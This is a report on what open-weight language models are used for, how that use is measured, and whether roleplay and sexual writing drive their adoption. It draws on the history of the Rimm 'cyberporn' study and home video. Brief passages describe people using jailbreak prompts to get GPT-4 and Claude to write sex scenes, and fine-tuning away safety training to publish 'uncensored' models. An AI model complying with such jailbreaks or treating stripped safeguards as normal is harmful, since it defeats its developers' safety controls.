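# What people use open-weight language models for, and what that means for safety

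## Open-weight models and how their use is measured

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Meta's Llama are among the best-known families. People use them to write software, translate documents, answer questions, tell stories and engage in sexual roleplay. Because people can run the weights on any suitable machine, nobody sees all of this activity, and estimates of how much is work and how much is play differ widely. These estimates matter for safety policy because developers and governments who want to reduce the harm these models do have to decide which uses to guard against, and at present they are partly guessing what those uses are.

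### Weights, training and copies

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It computes a probability for each possible next token by combining the tokens so far with its weights, which are billions of numbers, through many layers of arithmetic. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The trained weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough memory can run the model, even without the developer's knowledge.

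Makers of closed models do not release the weights. A person who uses Claude or GPT sends text to computers that the maker or a partner controls, and gets text back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, treats access as a scale. At one end are models that outsiders cannot use. Next come models that people can reach only in an app or through an application programming interface (API, a channel by which other software sends requests), then models whose weights are public, and finally models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" do not reach that last level. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that "open-weight" is the accurate term for them.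 The term applies regardless of licence, so Llama is an open-weight model even though its licence restricts what users may do.

The maker of an open-weight model gives up control over it after release. The maker of a closed model can log requests, block some of them, patch the model or withdraw it. For instance, Anthropic has imposed a 30-day data retention policy on business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Nobody can recall published weights. A download site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Tse and colleagues list the developer's loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of open release.

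Holding the weights also lets people change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra data to give it a skill or style, such as legal drafting or fluency in a minority language. Safety training is a similar process that developers use to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they rate highly. Because safety training works by changing the weights, later fine-tuning can undo it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed techniques designed to make models resist harmful modification. Some people deliberately remove or weaken a model's refusals and publish the result as an "uncensored" model. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken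 refusals by accident.

A model's size limits who can run it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which set a record for early popularity when it came out in August 2026, has 27 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, they take up 54 gigabytes, too much for the graphics card in a home computer. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight loses some quality but needs only about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold.

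People get these files from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The main one is Hugging Face, which reported in a spring review that it grew to 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). By December 2026 it held more than three million public models, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The same article puts the best open models two to five months behind comparable closed models on some benchmarks, so choosing an open model no longer means giving up much performance.

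### Four routes to a model

With local use, the model runs on the user's own machine. The program that made this practical is llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov began it in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models, and it now underlies easier tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, as *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) recounts. The models that Ollama supplies are compressed copies, which is why they run on consumer hardware, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026). No provider sees the requests. Under Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company has no access to prompts or answers that stay on the user's device, though it may collect the app version and a count of requests. (Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, and those requests do pass through its service.)

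Many people don't have hardware that can run the model they want. They can rent access from a hosting service, a company that runs open weights on its own computers and usually charges by the token. A router forwards each request to one of many hosts and handles the billing for all of them, so two companies handle each request. The best-known router, OpenRouter, stores metadata such as token counts and response times for every request. It keeps the text if the customer opts in, and sometimes without an opt-in, for example when a screening system flags possible child sexual abuse material. It also sorts a small sample of prompts by topic. The host has its own retention rules. The developer that trained the model sees none of this data unless it is also the host.

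A consumer app also hides the model from its users, who may not know that it is open-weight. Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, used to build its own models and now relies on open ones such as DeepSeek and Llama, its chief executive told *Wired*, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. In March 2026 the programming tool Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without advertising that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) covered the discovery. Kimi's maker then confirmed it in a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), and added that Cursor used the model through a host, Fireworks. So the app's owner can see the requests, and the host also handles them.

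A bank or a hospital can run open weights on private servers that it owns or rents, where only its own staff can read the requests. However, vLLM, a common program for serving models, by default sends its developers the type of graphics chip, the cloud provider and the model's architecture, according to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*. The report contains no prompts, and an operator can turn it off with one setting.

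### What each instrument counts

Traffic records come from the hosting route, and researchers cite OpenRouter's most because the company publishes them. Under the heading "What these rankings do not establish", OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) acknowledges that the figures leave out all use outside its own service, including by customers who go straight to a model's maker. The totals count tokens, not users, requests or dollars. Models differ in how much they write and how they split text into tokens, so the same task can use more tokens on one model than on another. The totals also exclude requests that a user or an app keeps private.

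Token counts also don't show what a conversation was about. A person or program has to read the text to find out. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this traffic, relied on automatic topic labels for about 0.25% of prompts. The study also leaves out local use and companies' internal systems. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, objects that this makes the smallest models look less popular than they are, since people can run them on a laptop. That objection is sound, but the post offers no data for its assumption that people mostly use such models for chores like translation and summarising. Mozilla.ai also promotes the idea of a tracking product that would fill the gap.

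Internet scans find a small part of the use that traffic records miss. Ollama answers requests through a network port, which some operators leave open to the public internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked such servers for a year and logged 152,137 addresses. This figure doesn't measure the number of users, and it overstates the number of machines because addresses changed quickly and a server was counted again when its address changed. The study also describes the exposed servers as largely a cloud phenomenon, so it provides little evidence about use on home computers.

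Researchers need transcripts to study what people say to models. Some offer a free chatbot to people who agree to let them keep the transcripts. Others study conversations that a careless operator has left exposed. Transcripts show whether a conversation is a dragon hunt or an explicit scene, while a label like "roleplay" could cover both. But either kind of collection can be unrepresentative, because people who know that a researcher keeps the transcript may hold back, and a leak from a roleplay app will contain mostly roleplay.

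Hub downloads are probably the easiest measure of use to misread. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts each web request for certain marker files, by default a small settings file that accompanies the weights, even if the request only checks the file's details without fetching it. According to the company's guide to its publisher statistics, the totals are not deduplicated by user, and figures for unique downloaders are a paid extra for large customers. A test script that reloads a model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while a host that fetches the weights once and serves a million people adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the histories of 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models to show which makers people turn to, but this kind of data can't show whether anyone ran a model or what they did with it.

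Surveys can count people, which the other methods mostly cannot, and they can reach local users. But they depend on what respondents know and will admit. A Cursor customer in March 2026 might have said sincerely but wrongly that they had never used an open-weight model, and anyone who uses one for sexual writing has a reason to keep quiet. Forum posts are a rougher substitute. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) sorted posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, by topic. It placed 23,123 posts in a group about comparing and developing models and 1,054 in the group about what people use local models for, so the forum offers little evidence of how hobbyists use their models.

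### People, requests, tokens and money

Much of the disagreement about open-weight models comes from people quoting different units. Suppose 1,000 people use these models. Of these, 600 ask questions and use 100,000 tokens each per month. Another 300 do roleplay and use 2 million each. The last 100 run coding agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task with little human typing. They use 50 million each.

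The monthly totals are 60 million tokens for questions, 600 million for roleplay and 5,000 million for coding. Agents use so many tokens because each step resends the instructions, the code and the results so far to the model. Calculating requests and spending requires more invented numbers. In this example, each request uses 1,000 tokens for a question, 4,000 for a turn of roleplay and 50,000 for an agent's step. The coders pay 15 cents per million tokens for a cheap model, and everyone else pays 2 dollars per million for a better one.

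| Invented example | People | Requests | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Roleplay | 30% | 48% | 11% | 58% |
| Coding agents | 10% | 32% | 88% | 36% |

Every column describes the same 1,000 people in the same month. Asking questions would rank first in a survey, roleplay in a count of requests, and coding in a count of tokens. Spending is the least stable measure. If the two prices were swapped, coding would account for 99% of the money. Real prices vary far more than those in the example. Aubakirova and colleagues found that users paid from about 4 cents to 35 dollars per million tokens across open and closed models. Downloads do not fit in the table because they depend on where people run the models. The hub might record a single download if all 1,000 people used one host, and at least 1,000 if they all ran models at home.

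Real figures show the same pattern. In one week of late October 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each processed 9 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Yet at about that time, Tencent's models together received 1.8% of text requests, and OpenAI's received 18.5%. OpenAI's other models account for some of that gap, but much of it must come from longer requests to Tencent's models. Two of the ten models that processed the most tokens that week were free versions, which would not appear in a ranking by spending.

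### Two disputes

Observers disagree about what drives demand for open-weight models. Some point to roleplay, meaning interactive fiction or conversation in which the model plays a character, and to adult content, meaning lawful sexual writing by and for adults (sexual content about children, or about real people without their consent, is a separate matter). They can cite Aubakirova and colleagues, who found that roleplay and storytelling made up over half of open-model use on OpenRouter. Others attribute demand to the need for cheap tools for coding, business and research, and can cite the many tokens used by agents as they spread in 2026.

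The other dispute is whether safeguards should be based on how people most often use models. Developers could focus on the harms that come with the most common uses, or on rare harms, such as help with a biological weapon, where a single success could kill a great many people. The choice depends largely on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means. It also depends on whether refusing adult content protects anyone or just sends users to a model without safeguards.

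## Whether adult content drove the adoption of earlier technologies

People who think sexual content drives demand for open-weight models can argue that it did the same for earlier technologies. In this account, pornography sold the first video recorders and paid for the early web, so its role in another new technology is unsurprising. The historical claim predates language models, and people have made it in stronger and weaker forms.

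### The claim and its mechanism

The boldest version of this claim is in *Pornography Drives Technology* (Johnson, 1996), an essay in the *Federal Communications Law Journal*. Johnson credited pornographers with advancing movable type, photography, paperbacks, videotape, pay television, premium telephone lines, the internet and Minitel, a French network of home terminals that came before the web. He called pornography a positive good because it encourages people to experiment with new technology, and compared online pornographers to explorers who build roads for everyone else. The essay's subtitle, "Why Not to Censor the Internet", shows that he was arguing against censorship rather than writing a neutral history. The journalist Patchen Barss later made a similar argument in his book *The Erotic Engine* (2010).

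In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000), Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, makes the more limited claim that pornographic products stimulated interest in video recorders, camcorders, Minitel, computers and the internet when these were still expensive. *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, an American Heritage article about an earlier paper of his, limits the claim further. Pornography followed every new information technology since the printing press, but the article dates its influence on the technology itself only from the second half of the twentieth century. The Italian writer Pietro Aretino was living off pornography in the early 1500s, half a century after Gutenberg, and a London dealer arrested in 1874 had 130,000 photographs. These examples show that pornographers take up new media on a large scale, but not that printing or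 photography depended on pornographers, which removes the oldest entries from Johnson's list.

The proposed mechanism has four steps. A new device is expensive and has few uses, so its first buyers need a strong reason to pay. Sexual material gives some of them that reason, particularly if the device adds privacy, as when a video recorder saves a trip to an adult cinema or a modem saves a trip to a shop. Sellers also have a reason to adopt the device early, because established channels won't carry their goods. In the early 1990s the big American online services, such as CompuServe and Prodigy, did not carry hard-core pictures, and several thousand small dial-up services opened to offer them. Finally, the early revenue pays for equipment and know-how, prices fall, and people with no interest in pornography buy the device.

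The argument depends mostly on that last step. Early buyers may well speed up a product's adoption, but they determine whether it succeeds only if other buyers would not have come without them.

Writers on the subject tend to conflate three claims: that adult content appeared early on a new medium, that it made up a large share of the medium's use, and that it decided whether the medium succeeded. Dates can show whether it was early. Calculating its share also requires a figure for the medium's total use. Showing that it decided the outcome requires a comparison, ideally with a case in which adult content was absent or on the losing side.

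### Video, telephones and the web

Home video best supports the historical claim. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and JVC launched its rival, VHS, a year later. Hollywood was then wary of selling films on tape, but adult producers were keener. The most commonly repeated estimates are that adult titles made up at least half of the prerecorded cassettes sold in the United States in the late 1970s.

Even if those estimates are right, they describe cassette sales, not how people used their recorders. When Universal and Disney sued Sony over home copying, their own survey found that about three quarters of owners used their recorders at least half the time to tape programmes and watch them later. The Supreme Court cited this survey in its 1984 ruling for Sony and treated such recording as the machine's main use. Adult films could have made up most of the tapes on sale and still been a minor reason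 for owning a recorder.

Recording time and licensing are probably enough to explain why VHS beat Betamax, without crediting pornography. VHS cassettes at first ran for two hours and Betamax cassettes for one, which mattered to anyone who wanted to tape a film from television. JVC also licensed many manufacturers to build VHS machines, which widened the choice and pushed prices down. Adult films came out on Betamax too, contrary to the common story that Sony lost the market by keeping them off the format.

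The later contest over high-definition discs is a better test, because the adult industry leaned towards the losing side. In early 2007 several adult studios favoured Toshiba's HD DVD, partly because disc-pressing plants were reluctant to make adult films in Sony's Blu-ray format. Some journalists predicted that Blu-ray would fail as Betamax had. But Sony had built a Blu-ray drive into the PlayStation 3, Warner Bros. abandoned HD DVD in January 2008, and Toshiba gave up on the format the next month. This shows that the format adult studios favour does not always win, though a single case can't refute a tendency, and adult discs had already lost much of their appeal by 2007 because anyone who wanted pornography could find it online.

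Premium telephone lines had other uses before adult content. The American broadcaster ABC used a 900 number in 1980 to let viewers vote on who had won the presidential debate. Adult recordings arrived about three years later and grew fast. In the six months to April 1985, callers in New York City alone rang them six to seven million times a month, according to a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, *Sable v. FCC*. Without the total for all premium lines, this figure doesn't show what share of calls went to adult recordings.

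Minitel is a poor example of the mechanism, although both Johnson and Coopersmith cite it. Its sexual chat services were notorious and profitable, but French households had the terminals because the state telephone administration gave them away, with an electronic directory to replace the printed one. The mechanism depends on keen early buyers who pay high prices, and such buyers played no part in putting Minitel into homes.

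Online payment is a stronger example. Time's *Online Erotica*, part of a 1995 cover story, reported that thousands of adult dial-up services charged 10 to 30 dollars a month and took credit cards, when few shops sold anything online. The five largest had annual revenues above 1 million dollars. This is good evidence that adult businesses were early to online payment, and it fits the idea that excluded sellers try new channels. It doesn't show that later payment systems depended on adult businesses. PayPal spread mainly through eBay, where people traded ordinary household goods.

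Streaming has a similar history. Adult sites were selling live video in the mid-1990s and may have worked out some of the techniques first, but YouTube banned pornography and still became the largest video site.

Claims about the size of the adult web often lacked a denominator too. A student project page at Stanford University repeats an estimate of 60,000 sexually explicit American sites in November 1998, which means little without the total number of sites. It also repeats a figure of 5 million hits a day for Playboy's website. A "hit" is a request for one file, so one visit to a page with twenty pictures could count as twenty-one hits. Download counts on model hubs have much the same weakness today.

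### The Rimm study and the 83.5% figure

In the summer of 1995, a number from *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway* seemed to settle how much of the internet was pornographic. Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published the study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* without peer review. He studied two separate systems. Bulletin board systems were private computers that customers dialled directly by modem, and most of the adult ones had no connection to the internet. Usenet was a worldwide collection of public discussion boards, called newsgroups, which universities and companies copied to one another, largely over the internet.

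Most of Rimm's data came from the bulletin boards. His team gathered 917,410 file listings from 101 adult boards. For 68 of these boards, it also had full records of how often customers downloaded each file. The team set aside text files, animations and vague descriptions, which left 292,114 picture descriptions. A program sorted these using a dictionary of 3,823 words, and the team checked about 10,000 pictures against their descriptions.

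With few exceptions, Rimm included only boards that held at least 1,000 adult images, so his data can show what the customers of adult boards preferred but not how much of the online world was adult. His counts also included sexual images of children, so they overstate the amount of lawful adult material.

The 83.5% came from Rimm's comparison of 32 Usenet newsgroups for pictures, 17 of which he had classed as pornographic. He counted 4,206 image posts in those 17 groups, or 83.5% of the posts in the comparison, which implies that the other 15 held only about 830. Pictures were a small part of Usenet at the time, since users had to convert each one from text code before they could see it. Mehta and Plaza (1997), in *A content analysis of pornographic images on the Internet*, counted 4,937 newsgroups on their university's system in April 1994 and found sexual image files in 17 of them.

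Rimm's own paper contained several much lower shares. The table lists them with a figure from a July column on Wordyard (1995), which reported that nine of 11,576 websites had pictures that would earn an R or X rating.

| Unit and place | Pornographic share |
|---|---|
| Image posts in 32 picture newsgroups | 83.5% |
| The 40 most-read newsgroups at one university | 32.5% |
| Usenet data, by size | 22% |
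| Usenet messages | 3% |
| All newsgroups available at that university | 2.9% |
| Internet backbone traffic, by size (Usenet only) | 2.5% |
| Websites | 0.08% |

The highest share is about a thousand times the lowest, partly because the shares were measured in different places and partly because they use different units. Pornographic picture groups accounted for 3% of Usenet messages but 22% of its data, because pictures take up far more space than text. Coding agents have a similar effect on token counts today.

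Several of Rimm's critics also mixed up units. They multiplied the 3% of Usenet messages by Usenet's 11.5% share of internet traffic and concluded that less than 0.5% of the internet was pornographic. That product has no clear meaning, because the 3% is a share of messages and the 11.5% is a share of data. Multiplying 22% by 11.5% gives the 2.5% in the table, about seven times as much. That is still far below 83.5%, though it leaves out any pornography that travelled by other routes.

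People exaggerated the 83.5% figure as they repeated it, but the exaggeration began in the study. Christensen noted in an account of the affair that Rimm had called it a share of all images posted on Usenet. *Time* magazine then agreed to keep the study secret in return for exclusive access, and made it a cover story. The writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, gave the total of 917,410 items and, in the next sentence, the 83.5%, without explaining that the two figures came from different systems. He mentioned the 3% and the 11.5% further down.

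In *Cyberporn*, a speech on the Senate floor on 26 June 1995, the Iowa senator Charles Grassley (1995) said that the university had surveyed 900,000 images and that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic". He had combined a total from the bulletin boards with a percentage from 32 newsgroups and applied the result to the Internet, which most of the boards weren't on. The claim could not have been true even of the boards, since Rimm had picked them for being pornographic.

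Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who taught management at Vanderbilt University, led the response. Hoffman had warned Elmer-DeWitt about the study's methods before the story ran, but the secrecy terms kept her from seeing the full text. Within weeks the pair posted their objections on the web. *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (Hoffman and Novak, 1995) critiques the study itself, and *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, on the site of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, lists their complaints about the magazine. Hoffman and Novak objected that Rimm had analysed descriptions of pictures on selected adult boards and could not generalise beyond them. They also found no evidence for the claim that trading sexual images was one of the largest recreational uses of computer networks, because Rimm had counted Usenet posts, not trades.

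In the best-known comparison, Mike Godwin, the foundation's lawyer, likened Rimm's study to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and using the results to describe the stock of Barnes & Noble, according to the R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*. Godwin also pointed out that the first study of its kind could not have found a trend towards more extreme material, since there was nothing earlier to compare it with. Elmer-DeWitt later said he regretted not distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet, according to a July 1995 ClariNews wire report.

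The critics were right about the 83.5%, but another of Rimm's findings deserves more attention than it got. At the university he studied, 13 of the 40 most-read newsgroups were pornographic, although under 3% of all available newsgroups were. The finding covers only one campus and doesn't weight the groups by readership, but it suggests that sexual material made up a sizeable minority of students' recreational use. That is respectable evidence for the historical claim.

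### What the number did in Congress

Grassley and others used the study to argue for restrictions, but the Senate had already held its main vote. On 14 June, twelve days before Grassley's speech, it voted 84 to 16 to add the Communications Decency Act to a telecommunications bill. The Act's sponsor, James Exon of Nebraska, had invited colleagues to look through a blue folder of pictures that a friend had downloaded. "The pornographers may become the primary beneficiary of the information revolution," he told them (Thaler, 1995, *From the Senate floor*). Patrick Leahy of Vermont had proposed that Congress study the internet before restricting it.

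Afterwards, Grassley cited Rimm's figures in support of his own bill, on which the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on 24 July, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 1995). Exon also drew the Senate's attention to the *Time* cover. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Internet Censorship Saga* (2005) calls the scare a large factor in the passage of the final act in February 1996. That may overstate the study's influence, since Exon had already won a large majority without it.

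The act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for displaying "patently offensive" material online where people under 18 could see it. In June 1997 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that provision in *Reno v. ACLU*. The government had argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet, which is the opposite of Johnson's claim. The Court rejected this argument because the internet was growing rapidly. That growth doesn't prove Johnson right either, because most newcomers could have joined for other reasons, such as email.

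Exon and Johnson wanted opposite laws, but both had reason to make pornography look central to the new medium. Exon could present it as a threat that required action, and Johnson could present it as a benefit that censorship would destroy. People on both sides therefore supported large estimates, and specialists in measurement were best placed to correct them.

### Which of the three claims survives

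The claim that adult content was early holds up well, though it was not always first. It made up a large share of particular markets in particular years, such as prerecorded tapes in the late 1970s, but the share tends to be smaller when measured against everything people did with the technology. None of these cases establishes that adult content decided the outcome, and Blu-ray's victory is evidence that it did not.

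For open-weight models, this history makes it likely that people who wanted sexual fiction were among the early users, as some early text-generation communities suggest. It gives no reason to assume that they remain the largest group, or that the models would have lacked users without them. Coopersmith argued that pornography influences a technology mainly before it matures and its price drops, and the price of running a language model has dropped very quickly. The roleplay share reported by Aubakirova and colleagues also covers only the traffic of a single router.

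## The case that roleplay and sexual writing drive demand for open models

The history of earlier media makes it plausible that people who wanted sexual fiction were among the first users of language models. Those who think such people are still the main users of open models have more direct evidence. Several times since 2021, a popular story or chat service has tightened its rules on sexual content, and some of its customers have switched to substitutes built on open weights.

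### Goedecke's argument

The bluntest statement of this view comes from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, a blog post of August 2025. OpenAI had just released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and Goedecke wanted to explain their uneven results. They did very well on some benchmarks but badly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and they knew much more about science than about popular culture. This reminded him of Microsoft's Phi models, which learned from textbooks and from synthetic data, meaning text that other language models generate. By his account, the Phi models also shone on benchmarks and disappointed in use. The researcher who led Phi, Sébastien Bubeck, had moved to OpenAI in late 2024, and Goedecke bet that gpt-oss came from a similar recipe. (Microsoft owns GitHub, where Goedecke works, but he said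 he had no inside knowledge.)

Goedecke argued that OpenAI chose a training recipe that makes a model less useful because it feared scandal. A company's name stays on an open model forever, while thousands of people try to strip out the safety training. He wrote that erotic roleplay is the main reason people fine-tune small models, and that any small community of people who run models at home is "at least 50% perverts". Training a model to refuse sexual requests is a weak defence, since fine-tuning can undo it. Keeping sexual material out of the training data works better, because anyone who wants the model to write erotica then has to supply the missing material. A bland model was also good enough for OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models and only needed its open ones to beat their Chinese rivals on benchmarks without embarrassing anyone.

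Goedecke offered no data for either claim about users. OpenAI, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, said it was cautious because attackers could fine-tune the weights to cause harm and it could not then revoke access. It tested the larger model for dangerous capabilities, including biological and chemical ones. Filtering the training data would help against both this misuse and the problem Goedecke described, so even if OpenAI did filter the data, we can't tell from that which problem it had in mind.

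His claim also covers only why people modify small models, and most people who use a model never fine-tune one. Erotic roleplay could be the leading reason to modify small models even if most people run the unmodified versions for other tasks, such as summarising email.

### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type whatever they want to do and a language model writes what happens next. It drew 100,000 people in its first week in late 2019 and had over a million players six weeks later, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. By early 2021 it depended entirely on OpenAI's models.

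Latitude, the company behind the game, then learned that some players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI prohibited such content, and Latitude agreed with the ban. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that Latitude had to either write its own filter in a hurry or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence. Latitude wrote its own and switched it on in late April 2021.

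The filter blocked far more than Latitude intended. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quoted a player whose character, a mother, could no longer hug her children goodbye. Staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged, and sometimes the same player's other stories. Latitude wrongly banned some people, including some for text the model had written. Community members found unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data, and Latitude then found more in OpenAI's base model. The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

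The same month, a security researcher called AetherDevSecOps found a way to read private stories in bulk and used it to estimate how many were sexual. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) covers 188,000 stories from four days in April, with at most five per player, and considers only what players typed. It classes a story as explicit if that text contains a word with no innocent use, and as "not safe for work" (NSFW) if it contains an ambiguous word. By this test, 31.4% of the stories were explicit, and 46.3% were NSFW, including the explicit ones.

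The researcher called both figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. That is reasonable for the first figure, but the second may be too high, because an ambiguous word can flag a story with no sexual content. The researcher then described the result as "almost half of the userbase", and Vice described it as roughly half the game's content, although one word in a long story was enough for it to count. Even so, players typed explicit words in about a third of stories, so the game clearly had a large audience for sexual fiction. That audience was using a closed model and had little reason to look elsewhere until the rules changed.

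Players who left AI Dungeon tended to go to NovelAI, HoloAI or KoboldAI. KoboldAI is a free program that runs open models on a home computer or a borrowed cloud machine, so nobody has a good count of its users. NovelAI is a subscription service that encrypts its customers' stories. In June 2021 it released Sigurd, a version of the open model GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and short stories. CoreWeave, the cloud company that ran it, reported 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers within about three months of launch. Even if all 40,000 came from AI Dungeon, they would be only 4% of the million players it had reached in early 2020, though many of those players had probably stopped by then.

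The dispute also made Latitude less dependent on OpenAI. The company ended manual reviews in August 2021 and began sending requests flagged by OpenAI's filter to its own models so that players could continue, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. It later changed its main supplier.

### Character.AI, Pygmalion and character cards

Character.AI opened its website in September 2022. A user writes a name, a description and a greeting for a character, and the model plays the part. The site grew to over 20 million monthly users and more than 10 million characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users.

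The company soon restricted sexual chats. In January 2023 it said it would not support pornographic content "at any point in the future", in a statement reproduced in PiunikaWeb's *Character.AI NSFW toggle could eventually become a premium perk* (2023). A petition that month, *Make Character.AI filter free* (2023), gathered 2,155 signatures. According to the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, users also set up two unofficial Reddit forums because the official one barred discussion of the filter.

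For these users, a stricter filter could interrupt a story that had been running for weeks. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes someone who wrote sex scenes with a character one month and "could not even kiss her neck" the next. People who posted such complaints often asked for or recommended other platforms with looser rules.

One substitute arrived in January 2023, when PygmalionAI released *pygmalion-6b*. The group fine-tuned it on 56 megabytes of dialogue, starting from GPT-J, which was also the base for NovelAI's Sigurd. Users gave it a short persona for the character, then the conversation so far, then their new message, which is close to how Character.AI works. The model's description includes a warning about X-rated output but doesn't mention Character.AI's filter, so only the model's timing and design suggest a link to the filter. There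 is also no reliable count of its users. The fine-tuning took only four data-centre graphics cards, so a few enthusiasts could have made the model whether or not many others wanted it.

Other hobbyists stored characters separately from the model. SillyTavern is a chat program that runs on the user's machine and can connect to many models, open or closed. It loads "character cards", which are ordinary image files that also contain a description, sample messages and a greeting. Someone can write a character once, post the card on a site such as Chub, and let others use it with whatever model they prefer.

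In 2023, many makers of roleplay chatbots preferred closed models. Those in 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models' Repressed Sexuality* praised GPT-4 and Claude as roleplay partners and used "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's rules, to make them write sex scenes. But the companies banned repeat offenders, and OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter to Janitor AI, a site for explicit roleplay, whose administrators had to host their own model. These botmakers turned to open models partly because they kept losing access to closed ones, which fits the idea that refusals drive demand.

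Meta's Llama models gave these services a better option than GPT-J. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, interviewed 18 developers and founders, most of whom called Llama integral to their work. The founders of eight services, including Janitor AI and Chub, said they used or had used Meta's models. Chub's founder started the site because of Character.AI's restrictions. In July 2023 he added a chat service built on Llama 2, priced from $5 a month, and by January 2024 he put the site's annual revenue at over $1 million. If everyone paid the lowest price, that would be about 17,000 subscribers.

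Some of that money came from scenarios that sexualised children. Weiss and Sternlicht found more than 500 on Chub, and described such scenarios as the site's most popular. The founder said he did not moderate the text that users submitted. Chub's revenue is therefore poor evidence of how much people will pay for lawful erotica.

Some apps hide their use of open models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and crime, found that the companion app Muah.AI had renamed two uncensored models, one derived from Mistral and one from Llama 3, as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Here too, customers paid extra for stronger models, including GPT-4, which is closed.

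### Why roleplayers choose open models

The most obvious reason people use open models for roleplay and sexual writing is that closed models refuse some requests. A closed provider can also block a scene, change its rules or close an account. Someone can train the refusals out of an open model once, and the change lasts. Closed providers' rules also affect people who aren't writing about sex. OpenAI's filter would have stopped sword fights in AI Dungeon, and Character.AI admitted in January 2023 that its villains were too calm and polite.

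Cost matters more for roleplay than for a quick question, because conversations are long and the software normally resends the earlier text at every turn. Suppose each exchange (a message and its reply) adds 250 tokens. Over *n* exchanges, the model processes roughly 250 × *n*²/2 tokens. A story of 200 exchanges is 50,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 5 million tokens to produce it. That costs 10 dollars at 2 dollars per million tokens, or 75 cents at 15 cents per million. Discounts for repeated text narrow this gap.

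A service can also have the model read only the latest 8,000 tokens of the story. This cuts the total to about 1.5 million, but the model can no longer use the beginning of the story. Cheap open models make it easier for a service to let the model read more of the story, or to charge flat prices like Chub's. The only running cost on a home computer is electricity.

Privacy also attracts users to open models. AI Dungeon's players had learned that staff could read their stories and that a stranger could download them. One botmaker told 404 Media that using a hosted model always carries a risk of someone on the other side reading. Only running the model locally removes that risk. SillyTavern runs on the user's own computer, but if it connects to a remote model, the text still goes to whoever runs that model.

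Finally, people want a character to stay the same. In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) recounts that users wrote of grief and betrayal, moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources, and the company began restoring the feature within weeks. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the same model for years.

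These reasons explain why roleplayers would choose open models, but only the first is particular to roleplay. A hospital also wants privacy, and a software company also wants low prices and a model that doesn't change without notice. *Open AI in the Wild* found much the same motives on r/LocalLLaMA, where members valued privacy, reliability and the chance to experiment as well as freedom from censorship.

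### Roleplay is not always sexual

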